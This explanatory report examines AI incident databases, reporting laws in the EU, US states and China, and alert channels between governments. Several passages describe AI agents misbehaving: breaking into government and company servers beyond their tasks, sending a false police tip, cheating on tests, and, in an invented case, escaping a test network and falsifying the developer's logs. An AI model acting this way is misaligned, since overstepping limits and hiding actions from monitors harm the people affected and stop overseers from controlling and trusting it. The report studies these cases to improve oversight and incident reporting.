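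2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify every article in the event separately, and the most common label wins. If the summary suggested an incident but two of the three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles describes either, the event drops out.
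4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds tags such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. Software looks for duplicates. It turns each summary into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing entries with the most similar vectors, and has o3-mini decide whether the new event belongs with any of them.

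The measure of similarity in the last step is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, meaning the summaries cover much the same thing, and is close to 0 when the summaries have little in common.

The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A fraud reported in March and again when it goes to trial in November could therefore become two entries. The OECD also doesn't verify what the news outlets report.

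This method is cheap and covers far more of the world's press than a team of editors could read, but it misclassifies some stories. In late June 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot swimmers in trouble and an app by Mexican students for predicting forest fires. The model's explanation for the forest-fire app was that using it could plausibly prevent harm, which is the reverse of the definition of a hazard. By November the explanations included a category called "beneficial use", so the OECD seems to have noticed the problem. The change is an improvement, but it means the monitor's totals from before and after aren't strictly comparable.

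Stranger entries remained on the OECD list in mid-November. Its hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Norway's decision to restrict new data centres. The summary of another hazard, from Hyderabad, mentioned significant financial fraud by hackers using AI agents, but according to the explanation below it, no harm had occurred. The same page listed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website, and all of these entries count equally towards the total.

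### Databases that rely on editors, and one that re-sorts

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, also relies mostly on press reports, but human editors decide what to include. Anyone can submit a report. If the editors accept it, they add it to an existing incident or give it a new incident number, and write a title, often with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The database covers harms and near harms, so forecasts and policy disputes are less likely to qualify than in the OECD's monitor.

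Human editors also introduce distortions, as the database's staff openly acknowledge. At least 15 of the 148 new entries for May to July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains this cluster in *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular series on the database's blog. Reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to read the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

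New entries can also describe old events. One from the same batch, added about five years after the event, concerns a woman whom police in Maryland allegedly arrested by mistake in June 2021 after a facial recognition lead.

The AI Incident Tracker, usually called the MIT tracker, classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and doesn't look for new incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it sorts them by the categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from earlier research. A language model, Claude Sonnet, first summarises each incident and classifies it by type of risk and by cause (whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment). The model then rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. For these ratings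 it is given only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led it to misclassify some incidents.

The tracker lets researchers re-sort the whole collection whenever they devise better categories. Re-sorting it by hand would take months. In spot checks, though, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of cases, so Mylius called any trends in the data illustrative.

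### The latest counts

| Source | Who decides what counts | Latest figure | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (12 November 2026) | About 21 a day since the end of June |
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | Entry numbers had reached at least 1697 (21 September 2026) | 148 from May to July, or about 1.6 a day |
| MIT tracker | A language model, using the AI Incident Database's reports | No independent count | Depends on the AI Incident Database |

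The OECD's total is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's, mainly because the two are compiled differently. Adding them together would count many events twice. Including the MIT tracker's figures would be a worse error, because they come from the same reports as the AI Incident Database's.

Both counts are rising. The OECD's monitor had about 16,133 entries at the end of June 2026 and 17,629 in mid-September. It added roughly 19 entries a day over the summer and has added about 22 a day since. The OECD's documentation gives the daily average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, which suggests that parts of it are out of date.

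Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME, and by October the 2025 figure had passed the 2024 total. Atherton counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 in the following three months. The count then rose to 148, with the Kosovo entries accounting for more than a third of that increase.

The rise disappears when incidents are measured as a share of all AI news. In a talk at an AI conference in January, the OECD (2026) described the rate of incidents among all AI-related events as stable, and it now says on its website that incidents have gone down as a share of AI news. But this share can fall while the number of incidents rises. If 20 of 1,000 AI news events are incidents one month and 30 of 2,000 are a year later, the share falls from 2% to 1.5% even though the number of incidents has grown by half.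 The extra news might be about something unrelated to safety, such as stock prices. It would be better to compare incidents with how much people use AI, much as aviation authorities count accidents per million flights, but none of these databases measures use.

The counts are more helpful for seeing what journalists pay attention to. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and privacy, and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and others are fading. A theme can fade because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

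### Why a rising count need not mean rising harm

The number of incidents in a database (C) is the number that actually happened (N) multiplied by the share that somebody reported (r):

C = N × r

If 100 incidents happen in one year and 10% are reported, the count is 10. If 80 happen the next year and 20% are reported, the count is 16. The count has risen by 60% while the number of incidents has fallen by 20%, so someone who saw only the database would think things were getting worse.

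The count of reported incidents can also fall while the actual number rises. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while the reported share falls from 20% to 10%, the count drops from 20 to 15. This could easily happen with deepfake scams, which made the news when they were rare but now get little coverage.

The 50% annual rise in the AI Incident Database's reports could reflect more incidents, more complete reporting, or both. If the share of incidents that people reported had gone from 10% to 15% in a year, the count would have risen by half even if the number of incidents had stayed the same. More reporters cover AI now than in 2022, and more people know that the database exists, so some increase in reporting is likely. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because people are using AI for far more things, but we can't tell from the database how much is due to each.

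Incident counts also don't reflect severity. The OECD's monitor recorded a teenager's death as one incident, and did the same when Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which were later recovered.

To work out N, a researcher needs an estimate of r, and no published study appears to have measured what share of AI incidents reaches these databases. One standard method, which ecologists use to count fish, is to compare two lists. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 50, and 25 appear in both, then the first database has caught half of what the second one found. If it catches half of everything, the true total is about 200:

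N ≈ (100 × 50) / 25 = 200

The method assumes that the two lists are independent. But the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend on the press, so both are likely to include the incidents that make headlines and miss the rest. The estimate would therefore be too low, perhaps by a lot.

Researchers have compared how the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database cover harm to workers. The OECD's monitor listed workers as affected in 600 incidents, while the researchers could find only 57 labour-related incidents in the AI Incident Database. Such cases were hard to find in both. Part of the gap comes from differences in what each database counts as harm. The OECD's monitor recorded the loss of 850 jobs at the airline Qantas as a violation of labour rights, though redundancies are usually legal.

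### What the databases miss

Failures inside AI laboratories are probably the largest gap in incident counts for anyone concerned with frontier AI. Journalists learn of them only if the company discloses them or someone leaks them. OpenAI disclosed six in September 2026 and started a new process for staff to report such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models, according to an Axios story quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The AI Incident Database had fewer than 2,000 entries for all companies and all years.

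An episode is not the same as an incident, because thousands of episodes may show the same model cheating on the same kind of test, with no harm to anyone. But if even 1% of 20,000 episodes met the OECD's definition of an incident, that would be 200 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database added from all sources between May and July.

Near misses rarely make the news, because reporters have little to write about when no harm occurs. Six of the 17 newest entries in the OECD's monitor in mid-November 2026 were hazards, the category where one might expect to find near misses. None of the six was a near miss; all were warnings, forecasts or arguments about policy. Hoefer explains that this matters because near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

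Industries that collect near misses have had to design systems for reporting them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and how close to actual harm an event must come. The creators of the news databases never really faced these choices because they rely on what journalists happen to find. A nurse who catches an AI system's wrong dosage in time has little reason to call a newspaper, so these databases are likely to miss such events.

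Countries with a small press, or one that foreigners seldom read, are also likely to be underrepresented. One editor found the Kosovo cases by searching local reports that media abroad had mostly ignored. There is no reason to think Kosovo is unusual, and a similar search in Laos or Paraguay might turn up just as many. The OECD's monitor is designed to balance countries when selecting articles to summarise, but it misses events that no outlet in its news feed has covered.

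Some harm goes unreported because the victims don't know about it. Job applicants who don't get an interview usually can't tell whether an AI system filtered them out, or whether it did so unfairly. The AI Incident Database has an entry about the company Eightfold, whose hiring tools allegedly scored applicants in secret. Developers also miss incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company didn't notice until late September.

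## National laws that require incident reports

A reporting law can reveal failures inside AI companies that the news databases miss, because it requires developers to report them to a public authority. The EU and California already have such laws, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The drafters of all four were thinking mainly of deaths and very large losses, so the laws are poorly suited to the AI break-ins of 2026.

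### The laws side by side

The table compares two duties in the EU's AI Act with three state laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
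| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
| Threshold | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
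| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Published | No regular summary | No regular summary | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
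| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Sharing abroad | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement | Foreign governments not among the listed recipients | "Other governmental entities", undefined | Foreign governments not among the listed recipients |

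The "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training the model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU's rule covers some models that none of the state laws cover.

### The EU's two duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The OECD's definition closely follows the Act's.

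A code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. A developer that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after it ends. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but Article 55 still binds it, so it must show that it complies in another way.

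The code sets a deadline for reporting cyber security breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. Fischer and Presta write that the European Commission has clarified that they are included, but only in non-binding guidance. A developer could therefore admit that its agent had broken into a company's systems and still deny that it had to report this.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, along with most of the Act. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so in practice Article 73 applies to few systems before those dates.

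### The threshold that three states share

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It is any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
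4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

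Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already occurred. If foreign spies copied the complete weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, although it might be the most important event of the year for national security officials. The fourth kind, which involves deception, comes closest to covering near misses. But the developer itself judges whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased" risk, and it has an interest in deciding that it didn't.

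The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only when an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that had lost control of a model might have no legal duty to report it if no one had yet been hurt.

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour clock starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California gives 15 days from discovery. Neither approach addresses slow detection. Hoefer uses the case of a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police to show that several clocks run at once. The company took over two months to notice the tip and then only days to notify the police, so a shorter legal deadline would have saved very little time.

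The reports can contain very little detail. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, at least on the standard form, whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer doesn't have to explain the cause, hand over logs or propose a fix. Under the EU code, a developer should describe the chain of events and the root cause, as far as it knows them.

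Any developer above the computing threshold must report, but in California and New York the main fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller laboratory that failed to report would break the law without risking those fines. For a company just above the revenue line, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. New York's legislature originally approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the amendment cut both by 90%.

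Large developers must also send all three states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could give officials an early warning, but they cover what the developer expects might go wrong. If a company has assessed the wrong danger, its summary will be reassuring even though the real danger remains.

The threshold could be hard to change in California. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but "critical safety incident" is not one of them. New York's new office has more freedom because it may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

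### The American federal steps of autumn 2026

No federal law clearly requires developers to report when an agent breaks out, as Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, could carry such a requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. The White House moved faster than Congress, using measures that don't require a vote.

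At the end of September the president released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta treat this as a form of self-governance, and breaking these commitments would not violate a reporting law.

In October, after Anthropic admitted that a model under test had submitted visa applications through a live government website, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", it told them, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But a task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. That would take an act of Congress or an agency willing to use powers it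 already has. The force also named no penalty in its statement.

The force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site. If this is right, it could encourage candour more than the threat does, since a developer's lawyers will want to know what liability a report might create before they let anyone send it.

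The ten voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are much more precise. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, groups them into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For preparation, the agencies advise developers to run incident drills and to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Developers should also open a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has affected them. This takes little effort and is useful because the owner of a server may notice an intruder before the developer does.

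The agencies list three tasks for the reporting stage: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim.

### What China requires

China's rules on AI reporting grew mainly out of its control of online content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider of generative AI that finds illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar material, took effect in January 2023 and require providers to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Neither set of rules requires a minimum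 amount of damage, so a single forbidden video can trigger a report. The rules might not cover an AI agent that switched off its own monitoring.

China has separate rules for cyber security incidents. According to the review *AI incident reporting*, an early draft aimed to bring scattered reporting duties together and to prepare for new threats, particularly from advanced AI. The final measures took effect in November 2025. Network operators generally have four hours to report a relatively large incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than any in the EU's AI Act or the American state laws. But the measures focus on the network that suffers an incident, so they might not cover a Chinese developer whose agent attacked a computer abroad. China also has no known equivalent of the American "control incident" category.

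### An invented case: the agent in someone else's server

Suppose a large developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. It puts an agent in a simulated network and tells it to break into one of the machines. A technician has left an internet connection open by mistake. The agent finds it, guesses a password and enters a freight company's server, where it reads some configuration files but no personal data. An engineer notices the next morning and stops the test. The freight company's services keep running, but the company spends $40,000 checking its systems.

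This is not a critical safety incident under the three state laws. The agent did not touch any model weights, nobody was injured, and $40,000 is far below $1 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk does include a cyberattack committed without meaningful oversight, as this one was, but only if the attack could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale and the harm follows. The agent did not deceive its developer either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no real breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold.

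Article 55 does not make clear whether the event had to be reported. Nobody died, the infrastructure kept working, and the cost could hardly be called serious harm to property. A developer that had signed the code might treat the event as a serious cyber security breach and report it within five days, whereas one that hadn't could rely on the Act's own definition. It could also argue that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, though that exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agent had reached the real world. Article 73 wouldn't apply even after 2027, because the Act does not class a hacking agent in a laboratory as a high-risk system.

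Data protection law doesn't help here. In the EU, organisations generally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach that puts people at risk, but only if it involves personal data. Even then, the duty would fall on the freight company, which may not know its server was accessed. American criminal law is also a poor fit, because the federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and here no person did.

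The case counts under the American federal practices because the agent took a significant action nobody had instructed it to take and went beyond the limits of its task. It might not have counted if the technician had typed the freight company's address into the agent's instructions by mistake, even though the intrusion would have been the same. The developer could then say that it had directed the agent there, and the agencies exclude actions that the operator directed.

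The next table shows what happens if the facts get worse in two different ways.

| Rule | Original case | The agent also falsifies the developer's logs | The intrusion also seriously injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, unless the testing exclusion applies |
| EU, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Yes, if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the model |
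| American federal practices | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Probably, with no stated penalty | Probably, with no stated penalty | Probably, with no stated penalty |
| China's AI content rules | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The developer learns almost as much about its failed safeguards from the original case as from the one with an injury, because in both it left a connection open and its monitoring missed the agent for a night. Whether someone gets hurt depends largely on which server the agent happens to find. Under the state laws, officials would therefore learn about these failures only after someone was hurt.

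### What GovAI would change

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI, published on 18 September 2026, starts from the fact that the public learned of that year's incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara makes seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
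- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways of attributing an action to a particular agent
- specify which data developers must preserve
- pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two changes would bring the freight company's case within the law. The state laws do not exclude internal use, and their forms include questions about it, but they require injury or a very large loss, which excludes most incidents inside a laboratory. The two changes therefore depend on each other, because a law that covered internal tests but kept the present threshold would produce few additional reports.

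Independent investigation is perhaps the most valuable of the seven recommendations, because a developer that writes the only account of its own failure can leave out embarrassing facts without lying. None of the laws requires such an investigation after an incident. Illinois comes closest by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this is the first such requirement in any state. But the auditor checks whether a company has followed its safety framework and the related rules, and is not specifically required to reconstruct a particular incident. Investigations would also depend on the fifth recommendation, since an investigator can do little if the company has already deleted the agents' logs.

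Aviation shows how a safe harbour might work. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and promptly reports it to a NASA-run scheme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A scheme for AI could similarly protect early reports of near misses, while leaving companies liable for actual harm and for anything they concealed.

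### Cost, over-reporting and security

Companies can reasonably object to the cost of wider reporting. An engineer could complete California's form in an afternoon, but it costs more to monitor thousands of agents, store records of what they did and pay people to read them. Companies running agents that can break into servers should arguably be doing this already. A small laboratory with one frontier model has a stronger objection, which legislators have partly accepted by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

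Over-reporting is a harder problem. If a law covered every near miss and one company reported 20,000 episodes a year, an official who spent an hour on each would need about eleven years to read them, and could easily miss the few that mattered. A company might even hide a damaging report among thousands of trivial ones, and officials could not fault it for reporting too much. This is a good reason not to require an individual report on every odd action within 72 hours, but a weak reason to ignore near misses. Developers could report serious ones at once and send the rest as counts by type every three months, when they already submit summaries of internal risk.

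Security is a concern too, because an office that collects reports of unfixed weaknesses becomes a target for attackers. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and California and Illinois limit access to material on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which gives an industry body's view, calls for timely notification of the "right sets of actors". That is sensible, but those actors may well include a foreign power company with the same weakness.

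The US state laws are particularly limited on sharing reports with other countries. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and Illinois has a nearly identical list. A warning for Germany or Japan would probably have to go through the federal government. New York's wording is loose enough that its office might argue that a foreign ministry is a governmental entity. The EU's AI Act expressly lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement to protect it.

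A plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company that wrote it, as Hoefer points out, and this may be the objection that matters most to the company's lawyers. A broader reporting duty without some protection could lead companies to write less down or investigate less thoroughly. But a generous safe harbour could let a careless developer escape responsibility just by reporting an incident. Kara's proposal to pilot the idea seems right, because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

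### Where the laws came from

None of these laws cites Bletchley, Seoul or any other declaration as its reason for requiring reports. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the first summit. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later and reached a political agreement in December 2023, a month after Bletchley. The summit could therefore have had some influence on the Act, but the text doesn't mention any. The Act does require the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice.

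California's law followed a dispute within the state over an earlier bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The legislature's findings in the new law cite that group. A bill analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, lists three advocacy organisations as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

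The law has two weaker international connections, but both concern safety frameworks and neither explains the duty to report incidents. According to the findings, major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which many companies had pledged to do at the Seoul summit. The law also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards.

New York's law uses much of the text of California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline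 is among the main remaining differences between the two laws.

Illinois then followed both states, the Daily Herald reported, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. The shared definition is easier for companies, which can use it in all three states. But a weakness in California's definition is now in three laws, and New York and Illinois adopted it before that summer's break-ins showed how much it would miss.

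## Channels for governments to warn one another

Reporting laws require companies to inform governments, but governments need a separate arrangement to warn one another. Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services that one of its agents has entered a Norwegian hospital's network and that a patient has been harmed. The warning would probably have to go through the federal government, and no known rule requires federal officials to pass it on to Norway.

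### The parts of an alert system

A working alert system needs six things:

1. A trigger, meaning a rule about which events to report. Without one, a cautious official sends everything and a nervous one waits for the minister.
2. A contact point in each state, with someone on duty at night who can understand the message.
3. A deadline.
4. A common format, so that the recipient can tell which systems are at risk without having to ring back.
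5. Confidentiality, because a government that expects a leak will leave out the useful details.
6. Follow-up, meaning someone who asks questions, finds out what happened and checks whether anyone acted.

A weak trigger for notification can make most of an agreement's other terms ineffective. If the deadline for warning other governments starts when an official decides that an event is "serious", a government can avoid being late by taking a long time to decide.

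States have built systems with all or most of these parts for nuclear accidents, outbreaks of disease and air crashes.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005 version, since amended) | Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention |
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | "Yes" to at least two of four questions, such as whether the event is unusual; some diseases always count | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft; also an incident that very nearly became an accident |
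| Contact point | National office reachable at all times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | National office reachable at all times, and the World Health Organization (WHO) | National investigation authorities |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | As quickly as possible |
| Format | Set items, including time, place, likely cause and weather | Set items, including laboratory results, cases and deaths | Set items, including aircraft type, operator and position |
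| Confidentiality | The reporting state can mark information as confidential | WHO holds back most details until the event meets certain conditions | Investigators protect cockpit recordings and witness statements, with exceptions |
| Follow-up | Affected states can ask for more information | WHO can ask a state to verify outside reports | An investigation that includes the manufacturer's country |

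### Where the older systems worked and failed

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell any other country. Two days later, workers arriving at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination had come from abroad. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, which is very fast for a treaty.

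The convention has made prompt warnings routine, but mistakes still happen. In June 2008 Slovenia warned its neighbours within hours of a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant, but it first used a form meant for exercises, so some of them thought it was a drill. A worse failure came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none said they did. Scientists later traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and the convention gave nobody the power to inspect.

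The health regulations are tougher in one respect, because WHO can act on press reports or a tip from a doctor without waiting for a government to report, and the state concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours. The system worked well in April 2009, when the United States reported two Californian children with an unfamiliar flu virus and WHO declared an international emergency a week later. It worked much less well at the end of 2019, when WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website. WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

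Governments also have a reason to stay quiet about outbreaks, because other countries may respond to a report by restricting travel. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days several countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Similarly, a government that reported a dangerous flaw in its leading AI company's model could expect foreign customers to cancel contracts.

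Aviation has the best follow-up of the three. The country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation, but the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can each send a representative. After an Air France jet fell into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators took almost two years to find the flight recorders. They recommended locator beacons that transmit for 90 days instead of 30, and regulators adopted the change.

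Governments can receive a good alert and still make a bad decision. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, American and Indonesian investigators identified a faulty sensor reading within days, and regulators warned pilots. The model stayed in service, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. States can also ignore the reporting rules. Annex 13 asks for a final report within a year if possible, but China had not published one by the third anniversary of a 2022 crash that killed 132 people.

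AI incidents are harder for other countries to detect than nuclear accidents or air crashes. Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Soviet help, and an air crash is difficult to hide. But a hospital that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone whose it was. Often only the developer's country could know, so other countries depend much more on its honesty.

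Aviation's joint investigations would be especially useful to copy because the country where an AI agent did damage has the victim's records, while the country where the developer is based can obtain the developer's logs. No current agreement on AI entitles investigators from the first country to join the second country's inquiry.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic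 Complexities*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart talks on AI. By then the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the number of incidents.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China gave much less detail publicly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) said only, in one sentence, that the two teams had discussed the subject. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept their export controls on AI chips out of the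 proposal. That probably helped, since the two governments were unlikely to settle the chip dispute in a week.

Six days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet by November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the agreement seventh, in almost the same wording. The main difference is the name of the technology, which the White House said the two sides had agreed to call "super intelligence" but the Chinese text calls "AI" throughout. The difference matters little by itself, but it may suggest that officials had not got far towards a shared definition of an incident.

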